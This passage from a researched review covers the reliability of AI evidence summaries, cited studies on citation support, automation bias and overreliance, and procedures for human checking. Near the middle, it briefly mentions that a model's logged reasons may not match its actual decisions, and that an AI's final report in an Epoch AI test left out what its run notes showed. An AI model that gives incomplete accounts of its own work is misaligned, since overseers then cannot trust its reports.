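Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the leading models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% of the stated facts for GPT-5 Mini, the weakest of these models, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

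These figures may make the problem look worse than it is. If a link came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it belonged only to the last one. The judge was a language model that counted uncertain cases as failures. When it judged relevance, it received only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the same limit applied to the fact check, it would have missed any result further down a long report. Developers have also released newer models since.

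Xu and colleagues found much better support in Google's AI Overviews. In March and April 2026 they submitted 55,393 trending queries and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims. About one in nine (11.0%) lacked support:

- For 7.0% of the claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the claim.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages conflicted with each other.

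The true rate could be as low as about 5.3%, because some summaries cited social media pages that the researchers could not read. Some weather forecasts and school closures also counted as errors because the cited pages had changed before the check. Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%. About half the queries were about sport, so the study is only indirect evidence about policy questions.

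The two studies also counted differently. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the summary supported it, and summaries cited eight pages on average. Onweller and colleagues checked each claim against the page linked to it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test, which put citation accuracy at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. A vendor's citation accuracy figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows how the vendor counted.

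Exact quotations help only partly. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested models that had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. For most models, the quotes gave the vast majority of claims at least partial support, but often not full support. For example, a claim that tutoring improves maths and reading might come with a quote that mentions only higher maths scores. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a model may also cite a page that refers to the original source, rather than the source itself, so a claim about a trial could rest on a newspaper's account of it.

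Software can catch many of these faults. *AtomCite* (2026) presents a tool for checking claims against the cited pages of long documents. It detected 97 to 99% of the errors that human annotators had confirmed, including every claim with no support. *GANDR* (2026) presents a similar tool for legal answers, which flagged 88% of the claims that annotators with legal training would have questioned, and 80% of its flags were justified. The paper acknowledges that the tool does not yet properly handle claims that something is absent. Such claims are common in evidence synthesis. For example, a reviewer may write that no trial followed tutored pupils for more than two years, which no single page could support.

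Neither a person nor a program can find missing studies by checking citations. Suppose an AI synthesis describes five tutoring trials accurately but leaves out two larger ones that found no effect. Every link works and every cited page supports the sentence that cites it, but the conclusion is wrong. A reader would need the search log and the exclusion list to discover this, or would have to search again.

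### What authors disclose

Authors could make much of this visible by reporting it. Zabaleta and Lin examined 888 papers on automating systematic reviews, published up to June 2025. Among those published since 2023, 38.0% of papers on software or commercial products reported no evaluation of the tool, compared with 9.3% of papers on language models. Many of the product papers may have used a tool to complete a review rather than to test it, and vendors may have published tests elsewhere. Still, an office that buys a product will often find less published evidence on it than on a workflow that researchers built.

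They also found that 52% of the 118 language model papers with a wholly positive verdict still reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. The two judgements are compatible, because a tool can save weeks of screening and still need someone to check what it excludes. But a manager who reads only the verdict could conclude that no check is needed. A language model did the first round of coding for these figures and the research team reviewed it, so the figures may contain some errors.

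Zabaleta and Lin used these findings to design PRISMA-LLM, a reporting framework to accompany PRISMA 2020, the usual reporting standard for systematic reviews. It has three layers:

1. **A checklist of 16 items for every review that uses AI.** Authors report the model and version, the prompts and settings, how many records AI and people each handled, who checked the output, and what errors they found.
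2. **Five levels of technical detail.** For bought software, authors give basics such as the product, version and settings. The next levels cover plain prompts, structured workflows, and systems that retrieve documents or act as a single agent. For several agents working together, authors also describe each agent's role and provide logs.
3. **Stronger testing where errors would do more damage.** This applies at any level if AI can change which studies the review includes, what data it extracts or what it concludes, especially if people check little of the output.

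The levels measure a product's complexity, not its risk. A simple product that decides by itself which tutoring trials to exclude needs more testing than a complex system that only drafts text for people to check in full.

If authors followed the framework, readers could see most of the workflow. They would learn less about how the tool selected sources, because authors can't report a semantic query that the vendor hides. The model version and access date might explain why a later run differs, but nobody can repeat the original run once the provider has withdrawn the model. Copyright and vendors' terms may also prevent authors from sharing the raw output.

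Zabaleta and Lin state that PRISMA-LLM is not meant to certify quality, and an author could complete every disclosure item and still produce a poor synthesis. The framework is still a proposal. The group that runs PRISMA has not endorsed it, and it has not gone through a formal consensus process or user testing.

### Whether AI could leave a better record than people

An automated synthesis could in some respects be easier to trace than a manual one. People who screen several thousand titles rarely write down why they rejected each one. A model can generate a reason for every rejection with little extra work, and the software can save it with the prompt, the model version and the date. If the largest tutoring trial were missing from the synthesis, an official could find exactly where the system rejected it.

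*Infinity Machine* (2026) shows how detailed such a record can be. For each autonomous run, this AI research system saves the goal, the tasks, the audits, the final report, and an independent checker's code and verdict. Its developers warn that a repeated session will produce different proposals, so a run can be audited but not repeated. Being able to audit is probably more useful to a ministry, because the official wants to know why this synthesis omitted the trial, not whether another run would have included it.

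Evidence synthesis is harder to check than the system's published results, which anyone can recheck with a program. No program can settle, for example, whether the certainty of the tutoring evidence is low or moderate. The reasons a model logs may also be unreliable, because it can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

A log can show what a final report leaves out, as Claude Fable 5's notes on its repeated training runs did in Epoch AI's test. But the log of a review with thousands of records would take days to read in full, so an organisation would have to sample it or have another program search it. The log would also have no entry for a study the system never found, such as a tutoring evaluation available only on a ministry's website.

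## When and why readers accept a wrong AI summary

An analyst with a brief to finish will rarely work through a search log. She will read the AI summary and decide whether it seems right, so the damage an error does depends on how well she can tell wrong summaries from right ones. She also loses good evidence if she rejects an accurate summary of the tutoring trials.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers usually give people a set of questions with AI advice, some of it wrong, and count how often they follow the wrong advice and how often they reject the right advice. Both counts are needed because a person can avoid the first error by rejecting all the advice, and the second by accepting all of it.

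Suppose analysts answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tutoring programme raised reading scores, with help from an AI that is right on 900 of them. They accept 95% of its right answers, or 855, and 80% of its 100 wrong ones. They reject the other 20 wrong answers, and because each question has only two possible answers, they get those 20 right. The analysts therefore get 875 right, or 87.5%, which is worse than the 90% the AI gets alone.

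In general, if the AI is right with probability $p$, and people follow it at rate $f_R$ when it is right and $f_W$ when it is wrong, their joint accuracy is

$$A = p f_R + (1-p)(1-f_W)$$

Readers are more accurate than the AI only if the wrong answers they correct outnumber the right answers they reject, that is, if $(1-p)(1-f_W) > p(1-f_R)$. In the example, they correct 20 wrong answers and reject 45 right ones. If they still rejected 45 right answers, they would have to correct at least 46 of the 100 wrong ones to be more accurate than the AI.

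If the analysts would have got 75% right without AI, then getting 87.5% right with it means the AI helped them a great deal, even though they made its answers worse.

Suppose a better model gets 980 of the 1,000 right and the analysts reject the same shares of right and wrong answers as before. They reject 49 right answers and only four wrong ones, so the joint score is 93.5%, which is 4.5 points below the AI's own score, compared with 2.5 before. But the number of errors they accept falls from 80 to 16. Better models therefore reduce the harm from overreliance even if people never get better at spotting errors, but they also increase the accuracy lost to indiscriminate doubt. Telling analysts to be more sceptical could lower their accuracy unless the extra doubt falls mainly on the wrong answers.

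This calculation gives every error equal weight. The few errors that remain in a good model's output may be the hardest to notice. An error that reverses the advice on a national programme also matters more than 50 misquoted sample sizes.

Summaries are also harder to score than yes-or-no answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. An analyst who rejects the claim that tutoring "also benefits reading" still doesn't know that reading scores fell slightly. If the summary omits the pupils who missed the final test, she has no statement to accept or reject. Agreeing with a wrong summary also isn't always the same as relying on it, because she might have made the same mistake alone. Careful experiments therefore include a group without AI, or record people's answers before and after they see the advice.

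### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research in the 1990s. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People without the aid monitored the instruments better. Those with it made errors of omission, missing events that the aid failed to flag. They also made errors of commission, following its recommendation even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were always correct.

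In evidence work, an analyst makes an error of commission by copying an invented follow-up trial into a brief, and an error of omission by failing to ask about drop-out because the summary leaves it out.

The participants who stood in for pilots in that experiment could check the aid by glancing at a dial. An analyst checking an AI summary has to find the trial report and read it, which may take an hour. This extra effort is a reason to expect more overreliance among analysts, and it also makes their overreliance easier to excuse.

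Researchers have studied underreliance for almost as long as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Later researchers used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to ignore accurate recommendations from a machine, for instance after seeing it make a mistake.

### Proposed causes

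Readers may trust a wrong summary because it is well written, and a language model describes an invented study as confidently as a real one. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested how 69 readers with machine-learning expertise judged research abstracts. Some abstracts were written by humans, some were written by a model from the full paper, and some were written by humans and edited by the model. The readers were confident that they could tell these apart, but they could not do so reliably. They rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, so better wording seems to have made them trust the research slightly more. But they gave the lowest ratings to the abstracts that the model wrote by itself, which suggests that fluent prose isn't enough. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small by current standards, and a better one might have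 scored higher.

Readers outside computer science also rated AI text lower. Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, sent blog posts about food policy research to 366 people in eleven African and South Asian countries. The posts written by ChatGPT-4 were easier to read according to a readability formula, but readers rated them lower than the human posts, except when a note disclosed that AI had generated the text and that researchers had reviewed and edited it. The groups did not differ detectably in what they said they would do with the research, though with about 90 people in each, the study could have missed small differences. Neither experiment tested whether readers noticed errors, so both provide only indirect evidence about overreliance.

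Saved effort is another likely reason that readers accept wrong summaries, because readers who learn less about a topic have less knowledge to check a summary against. Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, reports experiments in which people learned about a topic and then wrote advice on it. Those who used a language model's summaries gained shallower knowledge than those who searched the web. They also felt less invested in their advice, which was sparser and less original.

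People can also learn more from an AI summary than from a human one. In two experiments for *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that people recalled more facts about historical events from AI summaries than from expert blog posts or Wikipedia articles. This is compatible with the results that Hedrih describes, because those experiments compared a finished text with the work of searching, whereas Karell and colleagues compared one finished text with another. Skipping the search may leave readers with somewhat less understanding even if AI prose is easy to learn from, and that ease is an advantage only if the summary is right.

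When several people handle a summary, each may also assume that someone else is responsible for checking it. A reviewer can assume that the analyst will check the AI's work, the analyst that the reviewer already has, and the minister that both did. The evidence for this is mostly from laboratory studies of accountability. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an organisation can encourage overreliance by treating a system as authoritative, because staff infer that they don't need to check it. Nobody appears to have tested whether responsibility becomes diffuse in this way among people preparing a policy brief.

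The last of the usual explanations is that past summaries were accurate, and this is the hardest reason to fault. If one summary in 50 contains a serious error and a full check takes two hours, an analyst who checks them all will spend about 100 hours for every error she finds. Many managers would tell her to stop. But summaries that are accurate for well-known studies may not be as accurate for obscure ones. The analyst may not even have a record of accuracy to rely on, because if she has used 50 summaries without opening the underlying studies, she knows only that she noticed nothing wrong.

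### Giving up "I don't know"

Evidence often fails to settle a question, and a good analyst says so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether being offered an AI answer makes people less willing to say they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

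The researchers wanted the AI to be wrong, so they asked about details that people seldom write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of the questions wrong. In the first four studies (1a to 3), people in the AI groups could choose whether to ask for its answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically. Some groups in Studies 2 to 4 gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining to answer.

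| Study | People | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
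| 4 | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment. With no money at stake, people with AI were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Study 2 also asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100. AI raised average confidence from 37.7 to 73.5 when money was at stake, and from 29.6 to 75.9 when it wasn't.

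People were more careful when money was at stake. In Study 3, they asked for the AI's answer 4.5 times out of six, compared with 5.3 when nothing was at stake, and they got more questions right. The data did not support Marcoccia and colleagues' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payments on people's willingness to decline. Payments had a modest effect on declining with or without AI, and no significant effect in Study 2. Even with payments, declining among people with AI remained far below the level seen without it. Based on the averages from Study 4, a participant would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI and about four cents without it.

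These figures do not show that AI makes people less accurate in general. If the model had been right on nine questions in ten, people who followed it just as readily would have scored far above 27.5%. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

The drop could reflect sensible delegation even though the advice was wrong, which they also dispute. Participants could not easily have known how badly the model did on these questions, and someone who expects an assistant to be right most of the time has good reason to answer instead of declining. The loss of right answers is a clearer sign of harm. The AI groups answered more questions but got fewer right, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

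Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident. Neither payments nor time pressure eliminated this pattern.

The effect may not carry over from film trivia, with ten cents at stake, to policy work, where an error could mislead a minister. If it does, it would do most damage where the evidence is thin. For example, an analyst who would have written that nobody knows whether tutoring helps reading might instead pass on a chatbot's answer, with more confidence than she had before.

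### Changed opinions and memories

Many people now see AI summaries at the top of search results without asking for them. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none.

Both kinds of summary moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, the average person who read about benefits would be more favourable than roughly 60% of those who saw no summary. Summaries about harms also reduced people's support for related policies and their intention to act (by 0.23 and 0.21 standard deviations), whereas those about benefits had no significant effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top slightly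 strengthened its effect on attitudes but had no significant effect on policy support. Summaries about benefits were more persuasive to people who knew less about the topic or trusted AI more.

Xu, Dash and colleagues measured persuasion, not overreliance. Their summaries were one-sided but not necessarily false, and changing one's mind after reading new information can be reasonable. The concern for a ministry is that the side a summary takes may depend on the wording of the query. The experiment also measured attitudes after a single page, while an official preparing a decision would normally read more.

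Shopping studies have found similar effects with real product reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself, because the summaries were more positive. The source was available, but the summary had changed its tone, as a summary of a trial might by leaving out the word "may".

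A wrong summary might alter what people remember of something they have already seen. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people a short animation of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. A day or two later, the participants read a summary of it and took a memory test. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% correctly remembered whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that it made no difference whether people believed an AI or a human had written the summary, and that people with little trust in AI were just as susceptible.

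The researchers themselves had put the wrong sign into the summaries. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) notes that some coverage left this out. In a separate test, the researchers asked two AI models for 20 summaries of the animations, and 19 failed to mention the collision. That result comes from only one prompt and two nearly identical clips, and one of the models was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, older model. Describing a video is also a different task from summarising a report.

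Another possible explanation for the memory result is that some participants may never have noticed the sign and used the summary as their best source. Accurate summaries would then have helped people as much as wrong ones hurt them, and the two effects can't be separated without a group that read no summary. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading information from people has a similar effect on eyewitnesses, so the effect isn't unique to AI.

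Either explanation is a problem for an analyst. If she reads a tutoring evaluation and then an AI recap that wrongly reports a gain in reading, she may later believe the evaluation found that gain. Having read the original would protect her less than she thinks. But she can reopen the evaluation, whereas the participants could not rewatch the animation.

### When people resist

Some experiments have found more resistance. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe three experiments in the Netherlands, each with between 605 and 1,345 participants. Participants overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, and they were no more likely to follow it than the same advice from a human expert. But in one experiment they followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern the paper calls "selective adherence".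 This pattern did not appear in the experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert.

This is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to machines. It is weaker evidence that they catch a machine's errors, because people also follow bad advice from experts. The participants could also see the contradicting evidence, which an analyst reading a summary usually can't.

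Selective adherence would be a particular problem in policy work. An official who already believes that tutoring works may accept a favourable AI summary at once but send an unfavourable one back for checking. The checking would make her look careful, and she might accept only a moderate share of summaries overall, but the errors she missed would all favour what she already believed.

Policymakers also say that they don't want evidence from AI alone. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, reports on an experiment with 813 Italian policymakers. The registered plan, *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli and colleagues, 2025), explains the set-up. Each participant imagined having three months to develop a policy proposal and a budget that could partly go on an evidence synthesis. They then chose between two syntheses, eight times over. The options differed in who produced the synthesis,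 what it cost and how long it took:

| Produced by | Cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | €1,000 to €4,000 | 2 weeks to 2 months |
| AI | €250 to €2,000 | 1 day to 2 weeks |
| AI, with expert review | €500 to €3,000 | 1 week to 1 month |

Cost and delivery time varied at random within these ranges, so the researchers could separate policymakers' views on AI from their wish for something cheap and fast. At equal cost and speed, policymakers preferred AI with expert review to either experts or AI alone. They strongly disliked full automation, even after allowing for the time and money it saved. The dislike was weaker among those who learned that the AI had been validated, meaning that its output had been compared with that of human experts.

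The policymakers made hypothetical choices about what to commission and didn't read a synthesis, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error in one.

### Disliking AI and relying on it anyway

The same person could easily show both the Italian policymakers' aversion to AI and the film-quiz participants' reliance on it. A minister who would never commission a fully automated review may still accept a sentence in a brief without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. If machine-learning experts can't recognise AI-written abstracts in their own field, she is unlikely to do better, and her dislike of AI won't affect how she reads text she believes an analyst wrote.

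People can also misjudge what has influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products after reading an Amazon-style AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. The researchers had reversed the tone of some summaries, for example by turning praise for a camera's picture quality into a complaint. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, yet the AI summary sometimes moved their ratings more. Wang and colleagues call this "unrecognized reliance".

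Reading order mattered most. People anchored their opinion on whichever source they read first. Reviews could still shift an opinion formed from a summary, but a summary could do little to shift one formed from reviews. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This is fairly encouraging for an analyst who reads the tutoring trials after the AI summary, and more so for one who reads them first, but it doesn't help an analyst who only has time for the summary.

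Time pressure can lead people to rely on AI even when they don't trust it. That may be one reason most respondents to the APPAM survey used AI even though they saw its accuracy as a barrier. But they may also have checked its output, or used it only for work where errors matter little.

A promise of human review can also lead readers to accept AI text they would otherwise dislike. The Italian policymakers liked AI syntheses best when promised such review, and ChatGPT's blog posts no longer got low ratings when a note said that researchers had reviewed and edited the text. Readers who see such a promise have less reason to check for themselves, so their trust is justified only if the reviewers catch the errors.

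## Whether human checking catches the errors

Guidance on AI in evidence work usually relies on human review to catch errors. CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, writes that evaluators "must stay in the driver's seat". According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* on ImpactAI, a tool that charts the effects of policy interventions, both language models and people review the tool's outputs. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence for evidence synthesis*, Nussbaumer-Streit, Streit and Porritt call human oversight essential.

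"Human review" can mean that someone reads the tutoring brief for ten minutes and finds it sensible, or that someone traces every sentence to a page in a trial report. The first reader would miss many errors, because an invented trial looks like a real one and a missing "may" is easy to overlook. To correct an error, a reviewer has to look at the sentence that contains it, open the source, know enough to see the mismatch, and have the authority to get the text changed. If she managed each of the four steps nine times in ten, about a third of the errors would still get through.

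### The arithmetic of a partial check

Suppose an AI synthesis on tutoring contains 200 claims, and ten of them (5%) are wrong. An analyst checks 40 claims chosen at random, which on average include two of the errors. If she catches 90% of the errors she looks at, she removes 1.8 on average, leaving about eight in the synthesis.

In general, if a text has $N$ claims with error rate $e$, and a reviewer checks a share $s$ of them and catches a share $d$ of the errors she looks at, the expected number of errors she removes is

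$$R = N e \, s \, d$$

On average, the share of errors she removes can't exceed the share of claims she checks, however careful she is. The table shows what different amounts of checking achieve at ten minutes per claim, which is quick for a long evaluation report.

| Claims checked | Hours | Errors removed if she catches 90% | Errors removed if she catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
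| 40 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 200 | 33.3 | 9 | 6 |

Checking everything takes about a working week. That is short for a systematic review that would otherwise take more than a year, but impossible for a brief that the minister needs this afternoon.

An office might instead check a small sample to decide whether the whole synthesis is sound. The chance that a random sample of 20 claims contains none of the ten errors is

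$$\binom{190}{20} \Big/ \binom{200}{20} \approx 0.34$$

Even a perfect checker would pass a synthesis with ten errors about one time in three, because her sample would contain none of them. A checker who missed one in ten of the errors in her sample would pass it 38% of the time. If the synthesis had 26 errors, the sample would still contain none about one time in 20. A checker would have to sample 51 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten errors.

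A sample is therefore better for deciding whether to trust a synthesis than for repairing it. If one of the 20 claims is wrong, correcting it probably leaves most of the other errors in place, so she should check the rest or send the synthesis back. With a random sample, she also spends most of her time on claims that hardly matter. The advice to fund tutoring may depend on eight claims, such as the size of the effect, the pupils' ages and the cost per pupil. She could check all eight in 80 minutes and sample the others.

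### Why omissions escape

This arithmetic covers only claims in the text. The analyst could check all 200 correctly and still not learn that one in five tutored pupils missed the final test, because none of the claims mentions it.

To find an omission, a checker has to start from the trial report. She lists what a reader would need to know, such as who took part and how many dropped out, and looks for each item in the summary. To find a missing study, she has to search the literature again. Both tasks take longer than looking up a cited passage, and both depend on experience of reading trials, which she may lose if AI does most of that reading.

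She can save time by reading only a few studies in full, chosen at random. If the synthesis covers 40 trials and she finds that it leaves out something serious from two of the five she reads, the problem is probably common. If she finds no serious omissions, she has learned little, for the same reason that a sample of 20 claims with no errors is weak evidence.

### How often people open the sources

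A reviewer has to open the sources to catch 90% of the errors she looks at, and many people don't open them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources, in every combination.

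The first two columns of figures below show how often people answered correctly. The last column combines them to estimate how often people would answer correctly if the AI were right 90% of the time and they behaved the same way.

| Theta's answer came with | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong | Estimate for an AI that is 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 63% |
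| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 72% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 69% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 74% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and sources without an explanation protected best against errors. But with an AI that is usually right, people would do better with both sources and explanations, because they would reject fewer correct answers. Kim and colleagues make the same point in general terms, but note that people might behave differently with a more accurate AI, so the last column is only a rough guide.

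Even 74% is well below the 90% that such an AI would score alone. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong, so the correct answers often looked implausible. An analyst who knows the research on tutoring should do better.

People opened a source in only 22 to 28% of cases with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who ignored the links. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so opening a source may not explain the whole gap. The bigger worry is that people who opened a source were still wrong 63% of the time, although the sources were genuine and mostly accurate. Links also made people more confident in their answers when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 with no links or explanation).

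People opened sources more often in an earlier part of the same project, in which 16 participants answered questions with ChatGPT during a video call with a researcher. They opened sources about 64% of the time when sources were available. Being watched may have made them more careful. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, they still accepted it in nine of 13 cases, although they often had no sources to check.

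### Putting the evidence next to the answer

Checking may become more common if it takes less effort. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Participants could open two documents on each claim in the same window by clicking a box. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

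They also resisted errors better. Participants accepted 73.4% of the system's correct verdicts and 35.7% of its wrong ones, whereas people in the other experiment followed Theta's wrong answers at least 68% of the time. This difference may not be due to the layout, because the tasks differed in other ways. Participants could choose "do more research" instead of committing to an answer, and the instructions told them to decide whether the AI was reliable enough to use. Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show whether having them helped.

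At these acceptance rates, the analyst who checks 40 claims on tutoring would catch, on average, 1.3 of the two errors, but she would also query about ten of the 38 correct claims. Someone would then have to resolve about 11 queries to correct roughly one error. She may also check less carefully than the participants did, because only one in 20 of her claims is wrong, while half of the AI's answers were wrong in both experiments.

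Warren and colleagues had also removed the names of the sources, so participants had to judge the documents without knowing who wrote them. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An AI summary with many exact figures may pass a check for the same reason, even if the figures come from a weak trial.

### What explanations add

An explanation could help a reviewer see where the reasoning fails. In the fact-checking experiment, one group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the system's verdicts. But 83% of the third group opened all the documents, compared with 55 to 57% of those who saw an explanation. Some people seem to have treated the explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

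Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation looks sensible, whether it helps the reader reach a goal, and whether it matches the model's actual computation. An explanation that looks sensible but doesn't match the computation can give readers unjustified confidence. Nine of the 16 people in the video-call study believed to some degree that ChatGPT's explanations described how it had reached its answers. Sun's doctoral thesis reprints the fact-checking experiment, so it doesn't add a second test with people.

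Explanations are more useful for catching errors when they contradict themselves. Three of Theta's wrong answers came with contradictory explanations. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. People followed 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with a consistent explanation. However, the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. Most people also missed or ignored a contradiction that they could have found with simple division. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such conflicts. This would help when a summary reports a gain in reading in one paragraph and a loss in another.

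### Answering before the AI does

*Cognitive forcing* makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. For example, an analyst would read the results of a tutoring trial and write one sentence on what it found before opening the AI summary. If the two disagree, she knows what to check. If she reads the summary first, she may judge the trial by whether it seems compatible with the summary.

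Work on older systems gives this method some support. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which reported that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance. The finding that people anchor on whichever product information they read first also suggests that order matters. Neither result comes from evidence synthesis. The method also gives up much of the time that AI saves, because the analyst still has to read the trial.

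When two people independently screen records for a systematic review, an AI system could replace one of them. Suppose a lone reviewer wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies and a model excludes 3%, and the team keeps every record that either selects. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 0.4% of the relevant studies. The real figure would be higher because a vague abstract may mislead both, and the team would have more irrelevant records to read in full. But if the reviewer sees the model's decision first and usually follows it, the team will miss close to 3%, almost as many as if the model had screened alone.

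Rapid reviews could gain most from this arrangement, because they often use one screener. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues note that AI could improve the quality of these reviews by reducing the risks of relying on a single screener. They add that people who commission rapid reviews already accept more uncertainty in return for speed.

Warren and colleagues describe a different design, called *evaluative AI*, in which the system lists evidence for and against each possible answer and leaves the choice to the user. For tutoring, it might list the trials that found gains beside those that found none. The analyst would have no recommendation to defer to, but she would still depend on the system to find the trials.

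### The World Bank and IFAD procedure

Evaluators can also test a system before they rely on it, so that they know its error rate instead of guessing. The World Bank and IFAD's *Balancing Innovation and Rigor* (2025) is a guidance note based on the two organisations' own experiments. IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Applied to a large collection of project documents, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

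1. The team picks a task where a language model would save a lot of work and breaks it into small steps. One step might be to decide whether a document evaluates a tutoring programme.
2. It draws a representative sample of documents, and people label them by hand.
3. It divides the labelled documents into three sets. The training set helps the team write a first prompt, the validation set shows whether changes to the prompt improve it, and the test set stays untouched. The unlabelled documents form the prediction set.
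4. The model labels the validation documents and gives a reason for each label. The team compares its labels with the human ones.
5. The team uses the mistakes and the stated reasons to revise the prompt, then runs it again, until the results reach a minimum agreed in advance.
6. It measures the final prompt on the test set. If the results are good enough, the model labels the prediction set.

The separate test set matters because a team that revises a prompt 20 times against the same 100 documents will partly fit the prompt to those documents. The prompt will then score better on them than on new ones. After the last step, the team can also check a random sample of the new labels, in case the remaining documents differ from those it tested.

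The main measures are *recall*, the share of relevant documents that the model finds, and *precision*, the share of its selected documents that are relevant. Overall accuracy can mislead because, if only 4% of documents are relevant, a model that rejects everything is 96% accurate.

The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group accepted a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.60 for a first literature search in one of its evaluations. If 400 of 10,000 documents are relevant, a model at those levels selects 500 documents, of which 300 are relevant. People then read 500 documents instead of 10,000, but they never see the other 100 relevant documents, a quarter of the relevant documents. A single human screener who wrongly excludes 13% of the relevant documents would miss 52. The group asks for higher scores when more depends on the result, for example when judging whether a set of projects met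 its targets.

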